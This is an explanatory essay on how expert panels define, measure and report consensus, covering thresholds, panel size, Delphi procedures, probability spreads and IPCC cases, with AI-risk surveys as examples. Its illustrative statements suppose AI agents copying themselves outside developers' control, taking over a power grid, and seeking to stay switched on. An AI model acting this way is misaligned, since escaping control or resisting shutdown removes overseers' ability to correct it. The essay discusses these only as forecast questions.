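It is better to base a threshold on the consequences of a wrong label. *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* suggests that a panel may want a high level of agreement on infection control in operating theatres, where mistakes can do serious harm, but can accept less on research priorities. *Delphi based consensus study into planning for chemical incidents* (Crawford, Mackway-Jones and colleagues, 2004) reported consensus on 183 of 322 statements, each with more than 89% agreement. High thresholds make sense for emergency procedures that hospitals will follow without debate.

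A high threshold protects the public when a panel states that a product is safe, but it may do the opposite when the panel warns of a danger. Suppose 75% of an AI panel thinks that a new type of model could help amateurs make a biological weapon. If the threshold is 90%, the panel will report "limited agreement", and a government may take that as permission to wait. A panel could set different thresholds for the two kinds of statement, as long as it explains them, or keep one moderate threshold and always print how many members agreed.

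### What a small panel can show about the wider field

Nine of panel A's 12 members accept the statement. That result has no margin of error as a description of the panel, but using it to estimate what experts in general think introduces uncertainty.

If the 12 members were a random sample of a large field, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the field that accepts the statement would run from about 43% to 95%. At the lower end, if only 43% of the field accepted the statement, a random panel of 12 would contain nine or more supporters, as this one did, 2.5% of the time. At the upper end, if 95% accepted it, a panel would contain nine or fewer supporters about as rarely. A panel like this could therefore reach "consensus" even if most experts in the field don't accept the statement.

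Unanimity on a small panel also leaves doubt about how much of the field agrees. If 22% of the field would reject a statement, the chance that a random panel of 12 includes none of them is 0.78¹², or about 5%. By the usual standard (a one-sided 95% bound), a unanimous panel of 12 can therefore rule out only dissent above roughly 22%. Laplace's rule gives a best estimate of 93% support in this case, but the true figure could be a good deal lower.

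| Result | Panel of 12 | Panel of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% accept: 95% interval for the field | 43% to 95% | 59% to 87% |
| Nobody rejects: dissent in the field could be as high as | 22% | 7% |

Some researchers raise the threshold when their panel is small. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults* (2026), for example, required 85% agreement. On a panel of 12, that means 11 acceptances rather than the nine needed at 75%. If only 60% of the field accepts a statement, a randomly drawn panel of 12 would reach nine acceptances 23% of the time but 11 only 2% of the time, so the stricter rule makes a false consensus much less likely.

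But a higher threshold makes a panel more likely to miss a real consensus. If 90% of the field accepts the statement, a panel of 12 gets at least nine acceptances 97% of the time, but at least 11 only 66% of the time. Adding members works better than raising the threshold. With 40 members and a threshold of 75%, the risk of a false consensus in the first case is about 4%, and the panel would almost never miss a real consensus when 90% of the field accepts the statement.

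All of these figures depend on the members being a random sample, which they rarely are. Only 2% of the studies in Schifano and Niederberger's review drew members at random from within chosen groups. In 78%, the researchers picked people with particular characteristics, and in 29% they asked participants to recommend others, who may well think like the people who recommended them. Even a carefully drawn list doesn't guarantee a random panel, because people choose whether to answer. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 experts, either directly or through a colleague's nomination, and 20% completed the survey.

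The confidence interval covers only the luck of the draw. If organisers mostly invite people who already worry about AI, the field's true level of support may lie well outside the interval, and inviting more of the same people would make the interval narrower without making it more accurate. It is best to treat the interval as the least uncertainty a reader should have. (Members who influence one another also tell us less than the same number of independent experts.)

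A small panel tells us more when the field is also small. The calculations assume a large field, but only a few dozen people may know much about some questions in AI safety. If a field has 30 experts and a random 12 of them are unanimous, the other 18 could still include up to five dissenters by the same 5% standard. That is 17% of the field, compared with 22% for a large one. If the panel includes all 30 experts, no estimate is needed.

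### Fixing the rule before the vote

Panel A's ratings count as consensus under a 75% threshold, the 70/15 rule and the interquartile range, but not under an 80% threshold or the stricter version of Saeri and colleagues' test. Thresholds of 75% and 80% are both common, so someone who saw the ratings before choosing a rule could get either result and defend it with a rule that looks normal.

This needn't be dishonest. A chair who believes the blackout statement may sincerely think that nine out of 12 counts as consensus, but might have thought otherwise if the same nine had supported a statement that seemed foolish. Over a hundred statements, such small choices could bias the whole report towards the chair's views.

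Many researchers don't show that they defined consensus in advance. Of the 100 studies that Diamond and colleagues examined, 86 concluded that the experts had reached consensus, but only 42 of those 86 had set a threshold in advance. In Schifano and Niederberger's review, 36% of the reports stated that the researchers had defined consensus beforehand, 3% stated that they had done so afterwards, and the other 61% stated neither.

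Two reporting standards from 2024 should help. The 35-item ACCORD checklist requires researchers to define consensus, justify their definition and explain any departure from their original plan. *Delphi studies in social and health sciences* (2024) introduces DELPHISTAR, a standard for Delphi studies in both fields. Its developers kept an item only if at least 75% of the experts rated it 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale. *Delphi Consensus in Otolaryngology* (2025) used DELPHISTAR to check 86 studies on ear, nose and throat medicine. Most defined their criteria for consensus, but only three had good overall reporting by that standard. The studies often left out how the researchers chose the panel and when they decided to stop.

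A complete rule is longer than "75%". Before the first vote, a panel should write down:

- which ratings count as accepting and which as rejecting
- whether neutral and "don't know" answers count in the total
- how many members must answer for a result to count
- how to round the percentages
- what happens to a statement that passes or fails in an early round
- when the voting ends

Rounding can change a label. Eight out of 12 is 66.7%, which passes a 67% threshold if the panel rounds to whole numbers and fails if it doesn't.

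Many panels stop voting on a statement as soon as it passes, which can change the result. Gattrell and colleagues required 80% agreement from at least 20 respondents, and they held at least two votes on every item. An item about reporting the role of patients and the public got 87.5% in the first round. If the researchers had stopped there, they would have recorded a consensus. Support then fell to 73.1% in the second round and was 76.0% in the third, so the item failed.

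If a panel stops voting on a statement as soon as it passes, the statement can pass in any of several rounds, but later votes can't reverse the result. Under the older CREDES checklist, which *Youth-developed recommendations on public health planning for future pandemics* reproduces, researchers should decide in advance what to do with items after each round and when to end the study. The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of rounds, which Diamond and colleagues found in 70 of the 100 studies they examined.

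A rule fixed in advance can still give a silly result. The steering committee handled this well with the patient item. Its 11 members thought the item was essential for many kinds of study and voted unanimously to restore it. They published the failed votes, the panel's objections and their own reasons, so readers who disagree can argue the point. If an AI panel's chair similarly keeps a statement that failed the panel's vote, the label should stay "limited agreement", because "consensus" would credit the panel with the chair's decision. A note should explain why the chair kept the statement.

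### Three labels, finer scales or all the ratings

A panel can divide the range of possible results into any number of labels. Schifano and Niederberger found studies with three to five levels, including one that ran from "perfect consensus" through "wide agreement" to "large minority". They also mention two three-level scales that other fields could adopt. *A Delphi-method-based consensus guideline for definition of treatment-resistant depression for clinical trials* has its own three levels, and a study quoted in the ACCORD guide graded each statement U, A, B or C. The table applies these scales to three results from a panel of 12.

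| Scale | 7 of 12 accept (58%) | 9 of 12 accept (75%) | 11 of 12 accept (92%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (70%), moderate (60%), low (50%) | Low consensus | High consensus | High consensus |
| Strong consensus (95%), consensus (75%), majority agreement (50%) | Majority agreement | Consensus | Consensus |
| Strong (95% or more), moderate (61–94%), weak (51–60%) | Weak consensus | Moderate consensus | Moderate consensus |
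| U (100%), A (90–99%), B (78–89%), C (67–77%) | No grade | C | A |

Panel A's result is "high consensus" on one scale, "moderate consensus" on another and the lowest available grade on a third. All three labels are defensible if the report includes the definitions, but the wording matters because people will repeat the labels without them. "Majority agreement" fairly describes seven out of 12, but "low consensus" and "weak consensus" do not, because they suggest some form of consensus when five members haven't accepted the statement.

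Letter grades are less misleading, since readers can tell that they need to look up what "B" means. They also separate nine acceptances from 11, which the other three scales in the table don't. But on a panel of 12, U can only mean 12 acceptances, A 11, B 10, and C nine (or eight, with generous rounding), so the grades just encode the count, which is easier to understand.

On larger panels, each grade covers several possible counts, which simplifies the results, but more grades also mean more boundaries. For example, if 31 of 40 members accept a statement, the share is 77.5%, which falls in the gap between the top of grade C and the bottom of grade B.

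The alternative is to publish all the ratings. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* has a bar for each of its 98 statements, showing the percentage of experts who chose each answer, including "don't know". The number of people who answered appears beside each bar and falls from about 160 for the first question to about 113 for the last. Readers can apply their own rules to these charts and see at once whether the experts were divided, as in panel B, or undecided, as in panel C.

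Few people will read all 98 bars, so labels are still useful for finding the statements that matter. For a five-point scale, the label and the ratings fit on one line:

"Consensus (9 of 12 accept; ratings from 1 to 5: 1, 0, 2, 7, 2)"

The five numbers at the end are how many members chose each point. They would be 5, 1, 0, 1, 5 for panel B and 0, 0, 12, 0, 0 for panel C. Both panels would have the label "limited agreement", but readers could tell them apart by these numbers.

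## Agreement about probabilities and about reasons

Suppose one panel member thinks AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this century, and another thinks the chance is 30%. Both can accept the statement "The risk is not negligible", because hardly anyone would ignore a 1% chance of millions of deaths. If everyone else on the panel accepts it too, the label is "unanimity", even though these two members' estimates differ by a factor of 30.

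Putting a number in the statement helps less than one might expect. Take another invented panel of 12, panel D, whose members give these probabilities of a catastrophe:

0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 30%

If consensus requires 80%, the same 12 opinions can earn any of the three labels:

- "The risk is not negligible": all 12 could accept this, so it gets "unanimity".
- "The chance is below 10%": ten accept, so it gets "consensus".
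- "The chance is at least 1%": eight accept, so it gets "limited agreement".

A minister would probably find the first result alarming and the second reassuring. Whoever drafts the statement strongly influences the label, even if the panel fixed its threshold in advance.

### A consensus that something is possible

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop in July 2025 on using AI to do AI research. Participants from leading AI companies, government, academia and civil society discussed whether AI systems that improve AI could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which each improvement speeds up the next and people lose track of what is happening.

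Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report "broad consensus" that such scenarios are possible and warrant preparation now, but "widely diverging views" on how likely the scenarios are. They give no vote count or probabilities.

"Possible" is about the weakest claim a panel can agree on. Someone who puts the chance at 0.01% can accept it as easily as someone who puts it at 60%. The claim about preparation is more informative, since it excludes anyone who thinks the chance is too small to prepare for. But whether participants agree with it also depends on what the preparation costs. A participant who thinks the chance is 0.5% might want companies to report more about their research and still oppose anything more expensive.

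Agreement weakened as the options became more specific. Participants generally supported more transparency from AI companies, but they disagreed about how much should be compulsory and how much companies should disclose to the public rather than only to the government. They did not settle on any strong policy recommendations.

Toner and colleagues report the disagreement alongside the consensus in their first main finding, so a careful reader won't be misled. But the reader still can't tell whether the doubters think the chance is 10% or one in 10,000, and a government would respond very differently to those two figures.

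An anonymous poll would have taken a few minutes, and it is better than relying on an impression of what the group thinks. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about computer systems that could have experiences of their own, experts on AI research and policy estimated the probability that such systems would exist by 2040 and guessed their group's median estimate. Their average guess was 32%, but the actual median was 50%.

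The workshop report is very good on why the participants differed. Toner and colleagues describe four models of how automation might proceed:

- In the "explosion" model, AI does a growing share of the research, and each improvement makes the next one easier, until progress is hundreds of times faster.
- In the "fizzle" model, AI also does more and more of the work, but each round of research yields too little to keep the acceleration going.
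- In the "Amdahl's law" model, some tasks resist automation and hold back the rest. If AI made 90% of the work instantaneous but people still did the other 10% at the old speed, research could go at most ten times faster.
- In the "expanding pie" model, progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

People with different models can draw opposite conclusions from the same fact. At the time, the best AI systems struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software tools and predict that the problem would soon disappear. Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not settle the argument in advance. A panel could therefore agree unanimously about what AI can do today and still disagree about what it will be able to do by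 2030.

### Ways to report agreement on a probability

When members give probabilities, a panel can report how far apart their estimates are without asking anyone to accept or reject a statement. The simplest way is to give the median and the interquartile range. For panel D, the median is 2% and the interquartile range is 0.5% to 5%.

This is easy to read, but the width of the range can mislead. Compare panel D with panel E, which gives these probabilities for the blackout:

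30%, 35%, 40%, 40%, 45%, 50%, 50%, 55%, 60%, 60%, 65%, 70%

Panel E's middle half runs from 40% to 60%, a width of 20 percentage points. Panel D's is only 4.5 points wide, so panel D looks more united by that measure, but the top of its range is ten times the bottom. That ratio would matter to anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention.

Log-odds correct for this. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

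log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Equal steps in log-odds multiply the odds by equal amounts, so the step from 0.5% to 5% is much larger on this scale than the step from 40% to 60%. For panel D, the odds are about 0.005 at the bottom of the middle half and 0.053 at the top. Their natural logarithms are −5.29 and −2.94, so the spread is 2.35. For panel E, the spread is only 0.81.

Few readers will know what a spread of 2.35 means. A report could instead state that the odds at the top of the range are about ten times those at the bottom, which is the same information. (Log-odds also don't exist for 0% or 100%, so a panel has to decide what to do with a member who gives either.)

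A third option is to count the members whose estimates are within a stated factor of the median. With a factor of 3, that includes half of panel D and all of panel E. Applying the factor to the odds is safer than applying it to the probabilities. If the median is 50%, an estimate of 99% is within a factor of 2 in probability, but the odds differ by a factor of 99.

| | Panel D (catastrophe) | Panel E (blackout) |
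|---|---|---|
| Median | 2% | 50% |
| Mean | 5% | 50% |
| Middle half | 0.5% to 5% | 40% to 60% |
| Width in percentage points | 4.5 | 20 |
| Width in log-odds | 2.35 | 0.81 |
| Odds within a factor of 3 of the median | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Odds within a factor of 10 of the median | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

The last measure is the easiest to turn into a label. A panel could define consensus on a probability as at least 80% of members within a factor of 3. Panel E would then have consensus, but panel D would not. With a factor of 10, both would. For rare catastrophes, agreement within a factor of 10 may be the closest a panel can realistically get, but the report should print the factor beside the label.

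None of these measures shows whether the forecast is accurate. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) tested a council of AI advisors on forecasts of price changes. Their average error was 10.3 percentage points in the quarter of cases where they disagreed least and 21.1 in the quarter where they disagreed most. The advisors agreed most when prices were about to move little, and those forecasts were easy for anyone. A forecaster who always predicted no change would have had average errors of 9.9 and 21.2 points in the same cases. A panel of human experts may likewise agree closely that a catastrophe is unlikely next year without having any special insight into the risk.

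### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The largest regular source of probabilities from AI experts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since the summer of 2025. In *Wave 2* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025), 277 experts answered, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

LEAP uses no agreement labels. It normally leads with the median, and its wave reports can also give the range of answers. In Wave 2, the experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. The median was 60%, the middle half of the answers ranged from 30% to 81%, and a tenth of the experts said 10% or less. The median alone would not have shown how many experts thought this was unlikely.

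Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, also distinguish disagreement among experts from each expert's own uncertainty, since both make a forecast look uncertain. Suppose every expert expects some event around 2050, give or take 15 years. They agree completely, and all the uncertainty comes from each expert being unsure. If instead half firmly expect it in 2035 and half in 2065, the overall average and spread are the same, but all the uncertainty comes from disagreement. Across LEAP's questions, each kind accounted for roughly half of the total variation.

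A summary can easily blur the difference between how unsure each expert is and how much the experts disagree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers a survey from April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2100. Assuming that it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The range from 2039 to 2065 seems to describe how unsure a typical expert is, although it is easy to misread as the range of the middle half of the experts' estimates. Those estimates could be closer together or much further apart.

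Experts in the same survey forecast how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where level 8 is a "technology of the century", like electricity. Among those who had also answered nine months earlier, the share who thought level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. That is a majority, but experts on average gave level 8 only a 35% chance. A label based on which level each expert thought most likely would therefore overstate how strongly they expected level 8.

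Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the survey had instead asked about agreement, namely what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030.

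An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would answer 23%. So would an expert who saw a 23% chance that everyone would choose it and a 77% chance that nobody would. Only the second expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording within days.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports survey answers from May and June on catastrophic risk. The median expert estimated a 2% chance that by 2100 AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period if AI progress is slow, and a 10% chance if progress is rapid by 2030. The median probability of a much smaller disaster by 2050, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

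The institute's title for the last result, "more likely than not", is fair, because a median of 62% means that at least half of the experts gave that figure or higher. The 10% figure for a global catastrophe needs more care, because the written highlights give medians, which don't show how far the experts agreed.

Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk, because society has less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed 10% of humanity. An agreement label on the probability alone would omit both the shared reason and the disagreement.

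### When sceptics and worried experts talk

Discussion doesn't necessarily reduce disagreements about probability. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned about it.

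According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the concerned group put the chance at 20% and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved substantially towards the other. The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best cruxes was expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

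The institute had chosen people because they disagreed, so the gap does not show how divided AI experts are in general. Any combined figure would also be misleading. If every sceptic had said 0.12% and every concerned participant 20%, the median of the 22 answers would be about 10%, while averaging the log-odds would give 1.7%. A report on a panel like this should give the two groups' figures separately.

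The groups were much closer on a broader question, which covered severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, large falls in population and very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the harm could come and how severe it could be. Asking only about extinction by 2100 would not have revealed this.

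Other adversarial collaborations have had mixed results too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% described some change in beliefs and 24% described none, while 41% gave more complicated answers, for example that each theory had evolved a bit.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests that part of such a gap may come from asking for a single probability. Lohn divides an expert's view into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). The probability depends only on the first two:

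p = C / (C + N)

Lohn uses slightly different figures for the two groups, 0.1% and 25%, a 250-fold difference. The sceptics' view could be C = 0.0005, N = 0.4995 and I = 0.5, while the concerned group's could be C = 0.0005, N = 0.0015 and I = 0.998. Both groups would then see equally strong evidence for a catastrophe but disagree about how much evidence there is against one and how much is unknown.

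These numbers only show that such a case is possible, and nobody asked the two groups for them. Lohn thinks the groups probably did differ in how strong they considered the case for catastrophe. Probably nobody can tell a certainty of 0.0005 from one of 0.005, and a small change there would alter the probability a lot. Lohn's practical advice, which is easier to follow, is to ask experts for the probability and then ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome. If a panel's members give different probabilities but agree on the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe, they know to discuss the evidence against it next.

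Some disagreements come from what people know and how they picture AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two broad groups, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Perhaps the arguments persuade people who learn about them, or perhaps people who aren't worried don't read them. A panel could at least check that its members know the main arguments before they vote.

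Experts with the same training and the same evidence can disagree too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (2026), three psychiatrists used a shared scoring guide to rate a chatbot's answers to people with mental health problems. They disagreed most about the answers on suicide and self-harm, where safety mattered most. Interviews showed that each had a coherent approach to treatment, but the approaches conflicted. Three raters are very few, but the study gives a reason not to assume that low agreement means careless rating. If one psychiatrist puts immediate safety first and another wants to keep the patient talking, the average of their scores fits neither approach.

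### The same conclusion for different reasons

People can also agree on a conclusion while disagreeing about why it is right. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called such cases "incompletely theorized agreements" in a 1995 article of that name. Two people might both want to protect an endangered species, one because it could be useful to medicine and the other because they think humans have no right to destroy it. Sunstein saw such agreements as a strength of courts and democracies, because they let people settle a practical question without first resolving their deepest differences.

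The CSET workshop's support for better data on automated research may be an agreement of this kind. Someone who fears an explosion would want early warning of it, and someone who expects a plateau might want evidence to reassure others. Both can ask companies for the same figures without resolving their dispute.

Different reasons are harder to interpret when the conclusion is factual. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports on LEAP's survey from June and July 2026. The median expert expected rapid AI progress to raise US life expectancy to 95 by 2100 and economic growth in rich countries to 5% a year by 2050. Yet most groups' median forecasts for the world's average life satisfaction barely moved, reaching 5.5 to 5.6 out of 10 by 2040.

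Forecasters gave several reasons for this. Some pointed out that even the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic had hardly changed the average. Others expected that few people would share in the new wealth, or that AI would leave people without a sense of purpose.

If the reasons are independent, the conclusion is more robust, because it can hold even if one of them is wrong. But the forecasters would react differently to news. If governments shared the wealth widely, those who had worried about inequality should raise their forecasts, while those who relied on the long flat trend might not. The panel's agreement could then vanish quickly, without warning to a reader who had seen only "consensus". To warn readers, a panel could ask each member for the main reason behind their answer and publish the most common ones with counts.

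### Voting on premises and conclusions

A panel can even accept every step of an argument and reject its conclusion. Imagine three members who are judging whether AI systems will be able to black out a city for a day by the end of 2030. They agree that this is true if, and only if, two premises are both true:

| | AI will be able to take control of a grid | AI in control could keep the power off for a day | AI will be able to cause a day-long blackout |
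|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Member 2 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Member 3 | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Majority | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

The panel's judgements are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. If a rule gives all members equal weight and decides every statement in the same way from the votes on it, then for connected statements like these it can't guarantee that consistent members will produce a complete and consistent set of group judgements.

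A high threshold reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose two of 12 members reject the first premise and two others reject the second. Each premise has ten supporters, enough for consensus at an 80% threshold, but only eight members accept both, so the conclusion gets "limited agreement". If there are six premises and a separate pair of members rejects each one, all six reach consensus but nobody on the panel accepts the conclusion.

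The organisers could avoid the contradiction by voting only on the premises and deriving the conclusion, or by voting only on the conclusion. Suppose that each of the three members independently has an 80% chance of judging each premise correctly. If both premises are true, voting on the premises misses the danger about 20% of the time, compared with about 30% for voting on the conclusion. If only one premise is true, voting on the premises raises a false alarm about 9% of the time, compared with about 7% for voting on the conclusion. For a warning about a serious risk, voting on the premises seems better.

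Voting on premises also lets members judge only the questions they know about. A security researcher can judge whether AI could take control of a grid and leave the repair times to the engineers. But a derived conclusion shouldn't get its own agreement label, because the members may not believe it. If every member thinks each of the two premises is 70% likely, and the premises are independent, the chance that both are true is 49%. Every member could then accept each premise as "more likely than not" and reasonably reject the conclusion.

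For its main findings, a panel should therefore ask about both and label both. The energy ministry might read:

"Eight of the 12 panelists accept that AI systems will be able to black out a city for a day by the end of 2030 (limited agreement). Ten accept that AI systems will be able to take control of a grid (consensus), and ten accept that they could then keep the power off for a day (consensus)."

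This takes three votes instead of one, so it would be too much work for hundreds of minor statements. For the few statements that a government may act on, the ministry can see from the votes that the four members who reject the conclusion have two different reasons, and that settling each one requires a different kind of evidence.

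## How discussion, wording and dissent shape the label

A panel can give the same opinions different labels depending on how its members discuss a statement and how they vote, even if the wording and threshold don't change.

Suppose that seven of the invented panel's 12 members privately accept a statement and five reject it, well short of the 80% needed for consensus. At a meeting, four supporters and only one opponent speak, so the chair writes "consensus". If the chair asks for a show of hands instead, three of the opponents may see how the others are voting and go along with the majority. The vote would be ten to two, which also counts as consensus. In a secret ballot, the members would probably vote as they think, and the label would be "limited agreement".

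### Five ways to assign a label

| Procedure | Who decides | What goes on record | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair's reading of the room | The chair | Usually just the label, sometimes minutes | The chair mistakes silence for support, or listens mostly to whoever talks most |
| Open vote | The members | How each member voted | Members copy senior colleagues or avoid annoying an employer |
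| Secret ballot | The members | The totals | Nobody knows whom to ask about the objections |
| Delphi study | The organisers, who apply a rule to the last ratings | Anonymous ratings and comments from each round | Members drift towards the group's average, or the ones who disagree drop out |
| Line-by-line approval | Everyone in the room, since anyone can object | The final wording | Members weaken each sentence until nobody objects |

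The chair's reading is the quickest method and is good enough for minor sentences. For important statements, it is probably best to have members rate the statement privately, discuss it, and then rate it privately again. OTexts' *The Delphi method* calls this "estimate-talk-estimate" and warns that the loudest person may have too much influence on the discussion. If the panel publishes both sets of ratings, readers can at least see how much the discussion changed. (None of these procedures stops members from voting strategically.)

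The best-known example of line-by-line approval is the IPCC's summary for policymakers. Scientists draft the summary and governments comment on it. Delegates then meet for several days and go through it sentence by sentence. If they argue about a sentence for too long, a small group rewrites it separately. The scientists in charge make sure the new wording still matches the full report.

Line-by-line approval makes it hard for governments to disown the summary later, but authors have criticised the results from opposite sides. Kevin Trenberth, a lead author of the 2001 report, thought that some delegates had tried to weaken its messages, though he still called the summary reasonably balanced. Richard Lindzen, another author, thought that it hid how uncertain the science was. The leading American authors told the US National Research Council that delegates had changed nothing without the consent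 of the scientists who led the chapters, and that most changes had little effect. Readers can't check this from the summary, because it doesn't show who asked for which change.

### How a statement gets weaker until everyone accepts it

Imagine that the panel of 12 is judging whether AI agents will escape from their developers. This is how the statement changes over three drafts:

| Draft | Accept | Label |
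|---|---|---|
| 1. "Before the end of 2029, an AI agent will probably copy itself to computers outside its developer's control and run there for at least a month." | 5 of 12 | Limited agreement |
| 2. "In the next few years, AI agents could copy themselves to computers outside their developers' control." | 10 of 12 | Consensus |
| 3. "The possibility that AI agents could copy themselves deserves further study." | 12 of 12 | Unanimity |

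After the first vote, some members object that nobody has the data to justify "probably". Others think the developer would find the copy within days. The chair removes "probably", the month and the exact date, and five more members accept the statement. The last two still think escape is too unlikely to mention, so the chair asks what they could accept, and they suggest the third draft.

Every change answers a sincere objection, and no member has changed their mind about AI. But the third draft is of little use to a company deciding whether to pay for round-the-clock monitoring of its agents, because nothing that happens before 2030 could show that the draft was wrong.

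Deleting details is an easy way to gain votes because anyone who accepts a strong claim should also accept a weaker claim that follows from it. Members who find the third draft far too weak still think it is true, so they have no good reason to vote against it. So if the panel insists on unanimity, its most cautious member decides how much it can claim.

Numbers make this clearer. Suppose that the 12 members give these probabilities for the event in the first draft:

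1%, 3%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 55%, 60%, 60%, 70%, 80%

The chair wants to publish "The chance is at least *x*" with the highest *x* that the rule allows. If all 12 members must accept the statement, *x* is 1%. If ten must accept it, *x* is 10%, and if seven must, it is 30%. The panel's median estimate is 35%. On a larger panel, the unanimous figure will tend to be lower.

Requiring unanimity also weakens reassuring statements. All 12 members would accept "The chance is at most *x*" only if *x* were 80% or higher, which is too high to be reassuring. So a panel that needs unanimity will tend to understate danger in its warnings and safety in its reassurances.

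There is a good case for publishing the shared minimum anyway. If even the most sceptical member puts the chance at 1%, a government can take cheap precautions without choosing a side, and critics can't dismiss the figure as the opinion of a few worried people. Agreement on basic points has also influenced policy before. The IPCC's first report found that the world would probably warm faster than at any time in the past 10,000 years, and *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) credits that report with helping to bring about the UN's climate convention. The paper argues that once governments accept the basic science, they need a full account of the uncertainty, including extreme outcomes that a consensus may leave out.

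But the third draft is a poor statement of what all the members accept. "Every member thinks the chance is at least 1%" would be just as unanimous and much more useful. The panel could also print all three drafts with their votes, so readers could see where members stopped agreeing.

### The West Antarctic ice sheet

In a well-documented case, the IPCC left a number out of its 2007 report because its experts couldn't agree on it. The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise sea level by about 5 metres. In 2001, the IPCC expected the ice sheet to be stable until 2100 and gave a very uncertain upper limit for how fast it could lose ice in the longer term.

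New observations then undermined that view. In early 2002, a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf, on the Antarctic Peninsula, broke up in about a month, and the glaciers behind it began to flow faster. Ice-sheet models at the time could not reproduce the collapse or its effect on the glaciers.

The 2007 summary projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 cm by 2100. This range left out any future acceleration of ice flow in Greenland and Antarctica. The summary explained that understanding of these processes was limited and that there was "no consensus on their magnitude". It also gave no long-term figure for West Antarctica.

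This made the projection look more certain at a time when scientists' confidence was falling. Oppenheimer and colleagues, in passages reprinted in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, point out that the range was narrower than in the 2001 report and that its upper end was lower. A reader who compared only the numbers could have concluded that the danger had shrunk. A scientist interviewed for IEEE Spectrum's *Climate scientist questions consensus process* complained that reporters and officials took the range "as the full story" because the warning about the models was elsewhere in the report.

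In *The rapid disintegration of projections*, O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012) interviewed people involved and studied IPCC documents to find out why the estimate had disappeared. According to the long excerpts in Curry (2012), *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, new data were the main reason, but new writing teams and a new chapter structure also made agreement harder. The interviewees never mentioned pressure to reach a consensus, and the researchers accept that the IPCC authors may have been right not to force one.

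But the authors could have published the range of possible figures and stated that they disagreed. Other teams in the same assessment did something similar. The team that estimated climate sensitivity (how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles) showed the full spread of plausible values, and the working group on climate impacts gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution and stated its confidence.

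A January 2008 letter, summarised in India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), called it misleading to suggest that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC's authors to understate the risk. The later interviews partly support the letter, which is notable because Oppenheimer was one of the researchers. Still, the range misled readers whatever the authors' motives were.

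Caution may also have played a part. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2012) argue that scientists value restraint, which favours less alarming conclusions. In 1978, John Mercer warned that the West Antarctic ice sheet could disintegrate. Hansen (2007) recalls that people treated the scientists who called Mercer's paper alarmist as more authoritative, although it wasn't obvious who was right. If Hansen is right, a secret ballot might not have fixed the problem, because caution may have affected the scientists' real opinions too.

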